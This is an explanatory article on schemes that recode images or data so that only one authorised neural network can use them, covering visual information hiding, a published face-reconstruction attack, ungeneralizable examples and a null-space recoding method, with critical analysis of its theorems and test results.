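| CosFace | 89.4% | 89.3% | 0% (SphereFace) |
| SphereFace | 80.3% | 80.6% | 0% (CosFace) |

The service models lost almost no performance. The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem, because guessing among thousands of gallery pictures would also score close to zero. Some information about the face could survive without showing up in this test.

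Jang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Hidden Visual Information*, used a more sensitive measure. They hid faces in images meant to be readable only by an 18-layer network, then gave the images to a 101-layer AdaFace network set to wrongly accept 1 per cent of mismatched faces. It accepted 21.1 per cent of the true matches in one collection and 57.9 per cent in another. Random faces scored about the same, at 21.5 and 59.0 per cent. But on a third collection, LFW, the hidden images scored 14.9 per cent and random faces only 3.6, so the larger network could still extract a little information about the person's identity.

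AVIH also worked for ordinary classification. A ResNet-50 scored 95.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 pictures and 95.3 per cent on the hidden versions. An older method that trains the classifier on encrypted pictures scored 91.5 per cent on those pictures but only 11 per cent on normal ones.

### How an attacker can recover the faces

Su and colleagues trained 16 key models that differed only in their starting weights. When they hid a photograph using one model, they could not recover it using another. They inferred that a thief who knew the key model's design and training method would still be unable to recover the photograph without the starting weights.

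Su and colleagues also considered a thief with many pairs of original and hidden photographs. A network trained on these pairs could recover other photographs hidden with the same key model, but not those hidden with a different one. They therefore advise owners to change keys often.

Jang and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover faces without any pairs of original and hidden images. Their attacker has the hidden images and the service model's weights, as the operator of the cloud service would, but has never seen the key model. The attacker trains a substitute key model on the hidden images. If the substitute's output for a hidden image is close to the original face, the service model should extract the same features from the output as from the hidden image. The attacker can compare the two sets of features and adjust the substitute to reduce any difference.

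Matching features alone is not enough, because many meaningless images have the same features as a given face. Jang and colleagues therefore randomly flipped, padded and cropped the substitute's output before checking its features, so that the substitute could not rely on a fragile pattern of pixels. They also trained a second network to tell patches of the output from patches of real faces in a public collection, and trained the substitute to produce patches that this network would classify as real.

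The attack works better when more of the hidden images share a key model. The table gives the percentage of true matches that the separate 101-layer network accepted, again with 1 per cent false acceptances. AgeDB-30 is another collection of faces.

| Pictures used | AgeDB-30 | LFW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden images, before the attack | 21.1% | 14.9% |
| Reconstructions, 1% of images share a key | 62.8% | 61.2% |
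| Reconstructions, 3% share a key | 74.6% | 82.5% |
| Reconstructions, 10% share a key | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| Reconstructions, 70% share a key | 92.4% | 97.0% |
| Original photographs | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The results at 10 per cent varied widely, which probably explains the dip for LFW. At 1 per cent, the faces were too blurred for a person to recognise easily, although the network could already match most of them. At 70 per cent, the faces looked very close to the originals.

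An owner could use a separate key model for every photograph, but each model is hundreds of times larger than the small picture it restores. Jang and colleagues expect owners to use the same key for several photographs to save storage.

Someone with the authorised model's weights can use the attack to turn the hidden images into pictures that other models can read, but the attack does not help an outsider who has only the images. The attacker guides the reconstruction with the same information that the model needs to recognise a face. If a hospital used AVIH and the attack worked as well on scans, the hospital would have to trust the company not to rebuild them. The hospital would also need full access to the company's model to hide the scans, which Su and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

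### Data that only one network can learn from

A hospital may also want to control who trains a new model on its scans. Researchers had developed unlearnable examples, which are training pictures with a little added noise. A network learns to associate the noise with the label and so learns little about the pictures themselves. The noise stops everyone from training on the data, including people with permission. Ye and Wang (2024), in *Ungeneralizable Examples*, tried to make an exception for one network.

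Their authorised network has not yet learned anything when the owner chooses it. The owner fixes its design and its starting weights. A network with the same design but different starting weights counts as unauthorised. Another network, the generator, then adds noise to each picture within a limit of 0.04 in the ℓ∞ norm, so people can still recognise the picture. The generator learns to minimise a total of three losses:

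$$L_{all} = L_{gm} + \lambda_{fd} L_{fd} + \lambda_{ud} L_{ud}$$

The gradient matching loss, L_gm, keeps the data useful to the authorised network. Training changes a network's weights in many small steps, and the gradient of the loss on the training data sets the direction of each step. Ye and Wang take the authorised network's weights from several points in its training on clean pictures. They shape the noise so that, at each of these points, the altered pictures give a gradient in nearly the same direction as the clean ones. If the authorised network trains on the altered pictures from the same starting weights, it should follow a similar path and end up with similar abilities.

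The feature distance loss, L_fd, makes the data less useful to other networks. The owner cannot know which networks others will train, so Ye and Wang use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, as a stand-in. They push CLIP's features for an altered picture away from its features for the clean picture and for the name of the true class, and towards its features for the name of the least similar class, which for a cat might be "truck".

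The undistill loss, L_ud, defends against distillation, in which an attacker trains a network to imitate the authorised network's outputs. It favours noise that keeps the authorised network's answers correct and another network's outputs far from those answers.

Ye and Wang trained several networks on altered CIFAR-10 pictures and measured their accuracy:

| Network | Trained on clean pictures | Trained on altered pictures | Trained on altered pictures by distillation |
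| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 93.9% | – |
| ResNet-18 with other starting weights | 95.1% | 26.1% | 35.2% |
| ResNetC-32 | 93.0% | 36.1% | 47.6% |
| Simple convolutional network | 86.6% | 26.5% | 32.1% |

The undistill loss made a large difference. Without it, distillation brought the unauthorised ResNet-18 up to 87.1 per cent. The protection weakened when Ye and Wang authorised two networks at once, with the simple convolutional network reaching 43.3 per cent under normal training.

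Ye and Wang assume that attackers can obtain the authorised network, including its weights. An attacker with its starting weights could presumably train it on the altered pictures just as the authorised user does. The undistill loss makes it harder to transfer what the network learns to another network, but it does not stop the attacker from using the authorised one.

Control over training also differs from control over use, because misleading data can give a network bad weights while it is training, but a finished model's weights no longer change. If a rival company trained its scan reader last year on other hospitals' scans, this hospital's altered scans cannot undo that training. The noise might still fool the scan reader, as an ordinary adversarial example might, but Ye and Wang tested only networks trained on the altered pictures, not finished models. In *Catch-Only-One*, Wang and colleagues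 make the same objection to training-time defences in general, which they say offer "no leverage" once a finished model is using the released data.

Their own recoding method has the same basic aim as AVIH but replaces the long search for each image with a calculation from the authorised model's first layer. The four earlier designs compare as follows.

| Design | What the owner needs | What an authorised user relies on | Main weakness |
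| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friend-safe examples | The friendly and enemy classifiers | The friendly classifier | Works only against an enemy model the owner has |
| Reversible adversarial examples | A model to attack | The recovery procedure | Any model can read the recovered picture |
| Adversarial Visual Information Hiding | The service model's weights and a key model | The service model, or the key model to restore the picture | Someone with the service model's weights can reconstruct pictures |
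| Ungeneralizable examples | The authorised network's design and starting weights | Training from those starting weights | Does not control models that are already trained |

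## How does the subspace method recode data for one model?

In Wang and colleagues' method, one calculation on the authorised model's weights finds patterns to which the model's first layer hardly responds. The owner then adds a random mixture of these patterns to each picture. Recoding a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 0.11 milliseconds on one graphics card.

### Directions that a layer ignores

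The first layer of an image classifier is usually linear, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. (Most layers also add a constant to each sum, but it cancels out when we compare two inputs.) A matrix W holds the weights, with one row for each output.

Suppose a network's first layer takes three pixels and has two outputs, x₁ + x₂ and x₃. If we add 50 to pixel 1 and subtract 50 from pixel 2, neither output changes. The direction (1, −1, 0) belongs to the null space of the layer's weight matrix W, which is the set of all perturbations δ for which Wδ = 0. Because W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ, adding a null-space perturbation of any size to any image x leaves the layer's output unchanged. Later layers receive only this output, so the network's answer also stays the same.

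As Chen and colleagues pointed out, a layer with n inputs and m outputs has at least n − m independent null directions. In *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, Li and Short (2024) trained a network on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Its first layer had 32 units, which left a null space of 752 dimensions. They split each image into a part inside the null space, which does not affect the network's output, and a remainder at right angles to it. Then they combined the null-space part of one digit with a faint version of the remainder of another. One result looked like a 7, but the network classified it as a 2 with 99.9 per cent confidence. A second network had a null space of the same size, but different parts of the same images fell inside it. The recoding method depends on such differences between networks.

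### Directions that a layer hardly notices

A perturbation in some directions can have a small but nonzero effect on a layer's outputs. For example, suppose a layer takes two pixels and computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 1.01x₂. Every perturbation changes at least one output, but adding 50 to pixel 1 and subtracting 50 from pixel 2 changes the outputs by only 0 and −0.5, whereas adding 50 to both pixels changes them by 100 and 100.5.

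Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the weak and strong directions of any matrix. It writes the matrix as a product of three others:

$$W = U S V^\top$$

The columns of V are input directions of length one, at right angles to each other. Multiplying a picture by Vᵀ gives its coordinates along these directions. S multiplies each coordinate by a number called a singular value, and U turns the results into the layer's outputs without changing their overall length. Each singular value is therefore a gain, because a perturbation that moves the input by one unit along direction vᵢ moves the output by sᵢ. In the two-pixel example the gains are about 2.005 and 0.005, and the smaller one belongs to a direction close to (1, −1). Null directions have a gain of zero.

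Wang and colleagues choose a small threshold τ (tau) and keep every direction whose singular value is at most τ. These k directions and all their mixtures form the insensitive subspace, which always includes the null space.

### Two real first layers

ResNet-50's first layer processes the picture in windows 7 pixels wide and 7 high. With three colour values per pixel, each window contains 147 numbers, from which the layer computes 64 outputs. The matrix for one window is therefore 64 by 147 and has at least 147 − 64 = 83 null directions. Wang and colleagues measured the matrix's 64 singular values, which range from 0.0000000777 to 3.82, with a median of 0.59. The smallest is effectively zero, so there are at least 84 insensitive directions.

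The vision transformer ViT-B has no such guarantee. It cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns the 768 numbers in each patch into 768 outputs, a step called patch embedding. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, computed the null spaces of several pretrained models:

| Model and patch width | Numbers per patch | Outputs | Guaranteed null directions | Null directions found |
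| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-tiny, 16 pixels | 768 | 192 | 576 | 576 |
| ViT-base, 32 pixels | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| ViT-base, 16 pixels | 768 | 768 | 0 | 2 |
| ViT-base, 8 pixels | 192 | 768 | 0 | 0 |

ViT-B has many weak directions. Its singular values range from 0.0000368 to 9.57, with a median of 0.048, so half are no more than about 0.5 per cent of the largest.

How many of these directions count as insensitive depends on the threshold, τ. Wang and colleagues assume that a substantial share of a first layer's singular values fall below a small τ, a property they call spectral flatness, but they do not estimate the share. They report that 106 directions carry 99.0 per cent of ViT-B's spectral energy (the sum of the squared singular values), which leaves 1.0 per cent for the other 662. Yet their experiments set τ at 0.0001, and at least 278 of the 662 have gains more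 than 480 times that. If their ViT-B resembles the one that Liu and colleagues measured, its insensitive subspace at this threshold may have only a few dimensions. Raising τ to the median gain would add hundreds more, but would also increase the effect on the authorised model.

### Recoding a picture

The owner carries out these steps:

1. Take the matrix W from the authorised model's first layer and compute its SVD.
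2. Keep the k input directions with singular values of at most τ, as the columns of a matrix V⁽ˢ⁾.
3. Draw a list z of k random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero.
4. Compute δ = V⁽ˢ⁾z, which is a random mixture of the k directions. If δ is longer than 1, shrink it to length 1, then multiply it by a chosen strength λ.
5. Release x̃ = x + δ in place of the picture x.

The owner needs to do the first two steps only once for each model. These steps took between 0.2 and 148 milliseconds for the five models that Wang and colleagues timed. None of the steps requires training. The owner keeps V⁽ˢ⁾ and τ secret.

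Wang and colleagues measure the strength of a recoding by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, with lower values meaning stronger perturbations. At 20 dB, their usual setting, a pixel typically changes by a tenth of the range from black to white. At 0 dB, the typical change is as large as the whole range.

For models that cut pictures into separate patches, the method computes one patch-sized perturbation and repeats it in every patch. ViT-B divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 patches, so the same pattern appears 196 times, which might help someone remove it. The owner has to resize the picture first so that the pattern lines up with the model's patches.

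The list z can be random, but Wang and colleagues also allow a fixed code for each client or class. A hospital should avoid using a fixed code for each diagnosis, because all scans with the same diagnosis would carry the same pattern, and an outsider could sort them without reading the scans.

The matrix the method uses for transformers is less clear. Wang and colleagues define W as the projection at the start of the first attention block, but a perturbation to the pixels passes through the patch embedding first. Their argument about repeating a pattern in every patch works if W is the patch embedding itself, as it is for Liu and colleagues, so the rest of this section uses that definition.

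### Why another model reacts

In a two-dimensional example, the authorised model's first layer has a weak direction with a gain of 0.01 and a strong direction with a gain of 1. The owner adds a perturbation of length 10 along the weak direction, which moves the layer's output by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

Another model has the same two gains, but its directions are rotated by 30 degrees. The perturbation has a component of 10 × sin 30° = 5 along this model's strong direction and 10 × cos 30° = 8.66 along its weak one. After the gains, these become 5 and 0.087, so the output moves by about 5.0, which is 50 times as far as in the authorised model.

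| Angle between the models' directions | Movement in the authorised model | Movement in the other model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1° | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10° | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 30° | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 90° | 0.1 | 10.0 |

In more dimensions, Wang and colleagues measure misalignment with a number α (alpha). They sort the other model's singular values from smallest to largest, set aside its k weakest directions, and collect the remaining n − k directions in a matrix V′⁽ˡ⁾. Then they require

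$$\|(V'^{(l)})^\top V^{(s)}\|_2 \ge \alpha$$

The matrix product contains the cosine of the angle between each of the authorised model's insensitive directions and each of the other model's sensitive directions. Its norm is its largest singular value, which is the greatest share of any insensitive direction that falls among the other model's sensitive directions. It cannot exceed 1. In two dimensions, α equals the sine of the angle between the two models' insensitive directions, so it is 0.5 at 30 degrees.

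α can be high even when two models' insensitive directions mostly overlap. Suppose each model has 84 insensitive directions and they share 83, but the authorised model's remaining direction lies wholly among the other model's sensitive ones. Then α is 1, even though on average only 1/84 of a random perturbation's squared length falls on that direction.

The first version of the paper instead assumed that a first layer's singular directions line up with the directions in which the training data varies most. Taken strictly, this assumption would tend to give models trained on the same data the same directions, and so little misalignment. The revised version relies on α, which anyone with both sets of weights can calculate. However, to verify that models are misaligned, Wang and colleagues cite other models' accuracies on recoded pictures, which are a consequence of misalignment but don't measure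 its size.

### What the authorised model is guaranteed

Theorem 1 bounds how much recoding can change the output of the authorised model's first layer. The theory leaves out the rescaling in step 4 and assumes that the k entries of z are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ (sigma).

The insensitive directions are at right angles to each other, so δ is exactly as long as z. The layer multiplies each entry zᵢ by its gain sᵢ, and no gain exceeds τ. Therefore

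$$\|W\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i^2 z_i^2} \le \tau \|z\|_2$$

It remains to limit the length of z. Its squared length has an average of kσ² and a variance of 2kσ⁴. Chebyshev's inequality holds that the chance of exceeding an average by t or more is at most the variance divided by t². So with probability at least 1 − 2kσ⁴/t²,

$$\|W\tilde{x} - Wx\|_2 < \tau\sqrt{k\sigma^2 + t}$$

The owner can choose any positive t, and a larger t gives a looser limit that holds with higher probability. For 84 directions, σ = 1, τ = 0.0001 and t = 92, the first layer moves by less than 0.0014 with a probability of about 98 per cent. In practice the owner doesn't need a probabilistic limit, because step 4 caps the length of δ at λ, so the first layer never moves by more than τλ.

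The theorem applies to the exact recoded values. An ordinary image file rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels, and the rounding errors do not stay inside the insensitive subspace. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, a 20 dB perturbation of one ViT-B patch has a length of about 2.8, so at τ = 0.0001 it changes the first layer's output by at most 0.00028. Given ViT-B's average singular value, rounding alone would typically change the output by at least 0.018, more than 60 times as much. Classifiers already tolerate rounding errors of this size in ordinary photographs. But once the owner saves the picture this way, the authorised model's accuracy depends on that general tolerance as well as on the theorem. Some pixels would also fall outside the range from black to white, and clipping them would add further error.

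### How far another model must move

Theorem 2 compares this movement with the movement in an unauthorised model, whose first layer is W′. Both matrices must take the same inputs. A ResNet-50 window contains 147 numbers and a ViT-B patch contains 768, so comparing those two models requires first expressing their directions in the same pixels.

Let A be the table of cosines whose norm defines α. Then Az gives the perturbation's coordinates along the other model's sensitive directions. Write s′min for the smallest gain among those directions, which is number k + 1 in the sorted list. The model multiplies every coordinate in Az by at least s′min, and its response to the weak directions can only add to the total, so

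$$\|W'\delta\|_2 \ge s'_{\min}\|Az\|_2$$

The proof next keeps only p, the mixture of insensitive directions that A transmits most strongly. Since A has a gain of at least α along p, the length of Az is at least α times |p · z|, the size of z's component along p. That component is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If it is close to zero, the perturbation does little along p. Its probability density is at most 1/(σ√(2π)), so the chance that it falls within cσ of zero is at most 2cσ times this value, which is c√(2/π).

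Outside that case, the other model's first layer moves by at least cαs′minσ. Subtracting the limit from Theorem 1 gives

$$\|W'\delta\|_2 - \|W\delta\|_2 \ge \sigma\, c\,\alpha\, s'_{\min} - \tau\sqrt{k\sigma^2 + t}$$

with probability at least 1 − 2kσ⁴/t² − c√(2/π). The constant c can be any number up to √(π/2), about 1.25, but the probability reaches zero before c gets that high.

The two-dimensional example shows how cautious this bound is. With σ = 10, perturbations have a typical length of 10. If c = 0.1 and t = 1,000, the first term is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 0.5 and the second is 0.01 × √1,100 = 0.33. So with 90 per cent probability, the other model moves at least 0.17 further than the authorised one. A perturbation of length 10 actually moves it 4.9 further.

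### When the promise is empty

The right-hand side of Theorem 2 can be negative, in which case the theorem guarantees no damage, because the unauthorised model could move less than the authorised one. The term for the authorised model grows with the square root of k, but the damage term does not grow with k, because only one direction is kept in the proof.

To see when the bound is positive, set c at 0.1 and t at 10√k · σ². Theorem 2 then holds with a probability of 90 per cent, and σ cancels out of the comparison. The bound is positive if

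$$\alpha\, s'_{\min} > 10\,\tau\sqrt{k + 10\sqrt{k}}$$

| Authorised model | Directions k | Threshold τ | α · s′min must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-dimensional example | 1 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| ViT-B, if only two directions qualify | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| ResNet-50, with 84 directions | 84 | 0.0001 | 0.013 |
| ViT-B, with the threshold at its median | 384 | 0.048 | 11.6 |

The last case cannot work against a model with similar singular values. Since α is at most 1, s′min would have to exceed 11.6, and ViT-B's largest singular value is 9.57.

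Lowering the threshold does not necessarily help. If two models have the same singular values, s′min is the next value above τ, which may be barely larger than τ if the values rise gradually. When s′min is no larger than τ, the bound is negative for every permitted c and t, because the damage term is at most 1.25τσ, while the term for the authorised model is more than 1.55τσ even when k is 1.

The theorem therefore needs a gap in the unauthorised model's list of singular values, with k very small ones followed by a jump. A ResNet-50 window has roughly such a gap, because 83 of its singular values are exactly zero. But the gap has to come right after the k-th value. If the authorised ResNet-50 has 84 singular values close to zero and a separately trained one has 85, then s′min is close to zero and the bound is again negative. The owner cannot check this in advance without access to unauthorised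 models, and can at best test public models and hope that the others are similar.

Recoding can still work when the bound is negative. The average squared movement in the other model is σ² times the sum of ‖W′vᵢ‖² over all k insensitive directions, and every misaligned direction adds to that sum. If a model had a gain of 1 along each of 84 such directions, its first layer would typically move by about 9σ. The lower bound in Theorem 2 is at most 0.1σ when c is 0.1 and α and s′min are both 1. A bound based on the whole sum could also grow with √k, and would be more informative about the recoding that owners use, but the owner would need to know more about the other model than α and s′min.

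### Through the rest of the network

Movement in the first layer matters only if it affects the network's answer, and the size of that movement is partly arbitrary. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In such a network, multiplying the first layer's weights and constants by 100 and dividing the weights that receive its outputs by 100 would leave the answers the same but make the damage term in Theorem 2 100 times larger.

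Wang and colleagues therefore extend both theorems to the whole network. For each later layer of the authorised model, they take a number Lᵢ that limits how much the layer can stretch the difference between its responses to x and x̃. Multiplying these numbers together gives L. Applied one layer after another, the limits show that the model's logits move by less than

$$L\,\tau\sqrt{k\sigma^2 + t}$$

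This is the distance r in the logit-margin test described earlier, so an answer is safe if its margin exceeds √2 r.

For the unauthorised model they need the opposite kind of number. Each later layer must preserve at least a fraction νᵢ (nu) of the difference it receives, and ν is the product of these fractions. The logits then move by at least νcαs′minσ. The bound guarantees that they move further than the authorised model's if

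$$\nu\, c\,\alpha\, s'_{\min}\,\sigma > L\,\tau\sqrt{k\sigma^2 + t}$$

Small losses in each layer compound quickly. If 20 later layers each preserve 80 per cent of the difference, ν is about 0.012. With 84 directions and τ at 0.0001, α · s′min would then have to exceed about 1.15 instead of 0.013, even if L were only 1.

To support the limits on stretching, Wang and colleagues measured how far recoding moved an authorised ResNet-50's internal values at seven points, from early to late in the network:

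| Strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 dB | 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.102 | 0.005 |
| 0 dB | 0.192 | 0.564 | 0.099 | 0.403 | 0.299 | 1.506 | 0.067 |

The differences do not grow steadily with depth, which is good evidence that L stays manageable in this model. But the argument about unauthorised networks requires layers that do not shrink differences, and here the difference shrinks about 22-fold between the sixth and seventh points. If an unauthorised network's later layers did the same, they would remove much of the damage that the theorem relies on.

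Networks must shrink some differences between inputs to classify them. ReLU turns both −3 and −1 into zero, and a classifier that reduces 150,528 colour values to 1,000 logits has to give many different pictures the same output. No positive ν can therefore hold for every pair of inputs. Wang and colleagues require it only for the pair x and x̃. This condition can be met, but confirming it requires the unauthorised model's weights.

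*Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) gives examples of such shrinking. Pictures of a church, some golf carts and a flower pot all produced internal values so close to those for a picture of a boy holding a fish that the model put them in the same class. The researchers searched for these pictures deliberately, and a random recoding may rarely produce one, but the examples show that a large change to the input can have almost no effect on a network's internal values.

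### Overlapping windows

ResNet-50 also departs from the theorems because its windows overlap. ViT-B's patches do not, so the owner can fill each one with an insensitive pattern without changing its neighbours. ResNet-50's window moves two pixels at a time, and most pixels fall inside about 12 windows, so a pattern that is insensitive in one window can have a strong effect in the next.

For example, a layer might slide a window two pixels wide along a single row of pixels, one pixel at a time, and compute x₁ + 2x₂ from each window. The null direction is then (2, −1). Repeating that pattern along the row produces 2, −1, 2, −1. The first window contains (2, −1) and gives 0, but the second contains (−1, 2) and gives 3.

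With only one filter, the owner can get round this by using the row 2, −1, 0.5, −0.25, which gives 0 in every window. Adding more filters usually rules this out. In Li and Short's example, a 3 by 3 filter moves across a picture of 28 by 28 pixels without padding. It produces 26 × 26 = 676 outputs from 784 inputs, which leaves 108 null directions. A direction is null for a layer with six such filters only if it is null for all six, and six 108-dimensional subspaces probably share only the zero vector. When a filter's output is as large as the picture, even one filter usually has no null directions.

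ResNet-50's 83 null directions belong to the matrix for a single window of its first layer. The whole layer turns 150,528 colour values into 802,816 outputs, and because it has more outputs than inputs, it may not have a null space. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025), which covers faster ways to compute the singular values of convolutional layers, makes the same distinction between the window and the full layer. For a layer with c channels, a k by k filter and an n by n picture, the matrix for one window has c · k² singular values and the full layer has c · n².

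Wang and colleagues accept that their theorems are only approximate for ResNet-50, so for that model they rely on the small movements in the table above and on its measured accuracy. They count the other four models they tested as having separate patches, to which the theorems apply exactly. One of these is ViT-B, but it may have very few null directions to use, whereas ResNet-50 is guaranteed to have them. Of the models that Liu and colleagues examined, ViT-base with 32-pixel patches is guaranteed to have null directions and also meets the theorems' conditions exactly. An owner who authorised that model could choose from 2,304 null directions in every patch, and before any rounding the recoding would leave its output unchanged.

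## Does recoded data really work on one model only?

Wang and colleagues tested their method on five image classifiers: ResNet-50, ViT-B, DeiT-B, SwinV2-T and MambaVision-T. DeiT-B has the same design as ViT-B but was trained differently. SwinV2-T is a transformer that starts with small patches and gradually merges them, and MambaVision-T combines attention with a newer kind of layer called Mamba. All five models were already trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of pictures. For the CIFAR-10 tests, the researchers fine-tuned each model for ten passes through that dataset.

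The researchers made each of the five models the authorised one in turn. They recoded test pictures for that model at 20 dB and tested all five models on them. In the tables below, each row gives the scores for one set of recoded pictures, with the authorised model's score in bold.

| ImageNet pictures recoded for | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | SwinV2-T | DeiT-B | MambaVision-T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
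| No model (clean) | 80.3% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-50 | **80.2%** | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B | 0.0% | **81.3%** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SwinV2-T | 9.1% | 4.3% | **71.7%** | 7.4% | 12.9% |
| DeiT-B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | **79.3%** | 1.0% |
| MambaVision-T | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.7% | **81.0%** |

With ResNet-50 authorised, the other models do no better than guessing, which would score 0.1 per cent. ResNet-50's accuracy stays at 80.2 per cent at 0 dB, where the perturbation is ten times as large.

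Recoding for SwinV2-T worked worst in both respects. SwinV2-T's accuracy fell from 80.9 to 71.7 per cent, and MambaVision-T still classified 12.9 per cent of the pictures correctly, about 130 times the rate for guessing. To cover all five authorised models, the tolerance ρ would have to be at least 0.092 and γ less than 0.588. For ResNet-50 alone, ρ could be 0.001 and γ just under 0.801.

Wang and colleagues attribute SwinV2-T's loss to how it merges patches, and report that mildly tuning the chosen directions recovers the loss. The size of the model's first layer may also matter, because the layer turns the 48 numbers in each 4-by-4-pixel patch into 96 outputs and so has no guaranteed null directions.

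| CIFAR-10 pictures recoded for | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | SwinV2-T | DeiT-B | MambaVision-T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No model (clean) | 98.2% | 98.8% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | **97.7%** | 12.5% | 13.6% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| ViT-B | 10.5% | **98.7%** | 9.3% | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| SwinV2-T | 15.6% | 11.7% | **88.4%** | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| DeiT-B | 9.4% | 9.8% | 9.8% | **96.1%** | 5.5% |
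| MambaVision-T | 17.6% | 7.0% | 13.7% | 11.3% | **94.5%** |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent here, and most of the unauthorised scores are close to that. Small differences between them probably mean little. All ten scores in the last two rows are multiples of 1/256 after rounding, which suggests a test on 256 pictures instead of the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. With 256 pictures, a model that guesses would usually score between 6 and 14 per cent.

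### Same design, different weights

Wang and colleagues also tested recoded pictures on models with the authorised model's design but different weights. Accuracy stayed near chance for all five designs on both collections. In one CIFAR-10 test, a second ViT-B that scored 98.8 per cent on clean pictures scored 10.9 per cent on pictures recoded for the authorised ViT-B. In the ImageNet table, ViT-B and DeiT-B, which share a design, each score 0.0 per cent on pictures recoded for the other. Knowing which published design the authorised model uses is therefore not enough to read the data.

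Recoding may not shut out close relatives of the authorised model. Companies often fine-tune the same public model, and fine-tuning may barely change the first layer, which is the only layer the recoding depends on. If the hospital's contractor and a rival both fine-tuned the same public ViT-B, their models might have almost the same insensitive directions, and the rival might be able to read the scans. An owner would need to test such relatives separately from models trained from scratch.

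### Medical pictures, questions and text

The test closest to the hospital's situation used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. A fine-tuned ViT scored 99.2 per cent on both the clean and recoded photographs, while an unauthorised ResNet-50 fell to 0.0 per cent on the recoded ones.

The ResNet-50's zero accuracy is less reassuring than it looks. Wang and colleagues note that more than 80 per cent of the test pictures were positives. If the task was yes-or-no, as the word "positives" suggests, reversing the model's answers would make them all correct. If there were more classes, the model may have given the same wrong answer to every picture. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases. A better measure would be how much the model's outputs still depend on the diagnosis.

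The researchers then tested two models that answer questions about pictures, using MMBench, a large set of multiple-choice questions. They authorised InternVL3-1B but not Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Type of question | InternVL3, clean | InternVL3, recoded | Qwen2.5-VL, clean | Qwen2.5-VL, recoded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 72.7% | 72.6% | 78.8% | 18.3% |
| Coarse perception | 82.4% | 82.0% | 83.1% | 15.6% |
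| Fine perception, one object | 79.4% | 78.9% | 84.9% | 12.8% |
| Fine perception, several objects | 58.7% | 58.3% | 69.2% | 17.0% |
| Attribute reasoning | 77.4% | 77.8% | 81.3% | 29.2% |
| Relation reasoning | 66.8% | 67.3% | 75.4% | 22.3% |
| Logic reasoning | 50.3% | 50.9% | 66.5% | 17.3% |

Qwen2.5-VL was the better model on clean pictures, so general weakness doesn't explain its drop in score. Some of its remaining score probably comes from guessing, or from questions it can answer without seeing the picture. Testing it with blank pictures would show how much.

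Wang and colleagues also showed one recoded street photograph to several commercial models. InternVL3, the authorised model, described the street. GPT-5 described "multicolored visual static with a subtle grid structure", Claude Sonnet 4.5 described random digital noise, Kimi k1.5 a woven fabric and Grok 4 a stereogram. All of them described the clean photograph as a busy street with yellow taxis. This demonstration used a single picture and models from 2025, so it doesn't measure how reliably the recoding works. It also doesn't test whether a model could recover the scene if someone asked it to process the image first.

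Results for text are more mixed. A word cannot change by a small amount, so the method alters the list of numbers that represents each word inside a language model. The owner would have to release those numbers instead of readable text. On GLUE, a collection of English-language tests, the method separates authorised from unauthorised models less well on some tasks. RoBERTa, an unauthorised language model, still scores 63.5 on STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are in meaning. STS-B scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, so guessing would score about zero. An owner could not rely on recoding to keep RoBERTa from using that data.

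### How large is the perturbation?

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the size of a perturbation with the largest value a picture can hold:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{peak}}{\text{RMSE}}\right)$$

RMSE, the root-mean-square error, is the square root of the average squared change to the colour values. At 20 dB, the peak is ten times the RMSE. Ordinary pictures store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the peak is 255 and an RMSE of 25.5 gives 20 dB.

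Wang and colleagues use a peak of 255, but they calculate the error on normalised inputs. Normalisation subtracts an average from each colour value and divides the result by a typical spread before the picture enters the model. With the usual settings for ResNet-50, black becomes about −2.0 and white about 2.4, averaged over the three colours, which gives a range of about 4.4. An RMSE of 25.5 on that scale is almost six times the distance from black to white.

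| PSNR with a peak of 255 | RMSE | Share of the black-to-white range, ordinary pixels | Share of the range, normalised inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 dB | 14.3 | 6% | 320% |
| 20 dB | 25.5 | 10% | 580% |
| 0 dB | 255 | 100% | 5,800% |

If the researchers had set the peak at 4.4 to match the normalised range, their 20 dB setting would have been about −15 dB. The earlier description of 20 dB as a tenth of the black-to-white range holds only for ordinary pixel values, and so does the comparison with rounding errors based on it.

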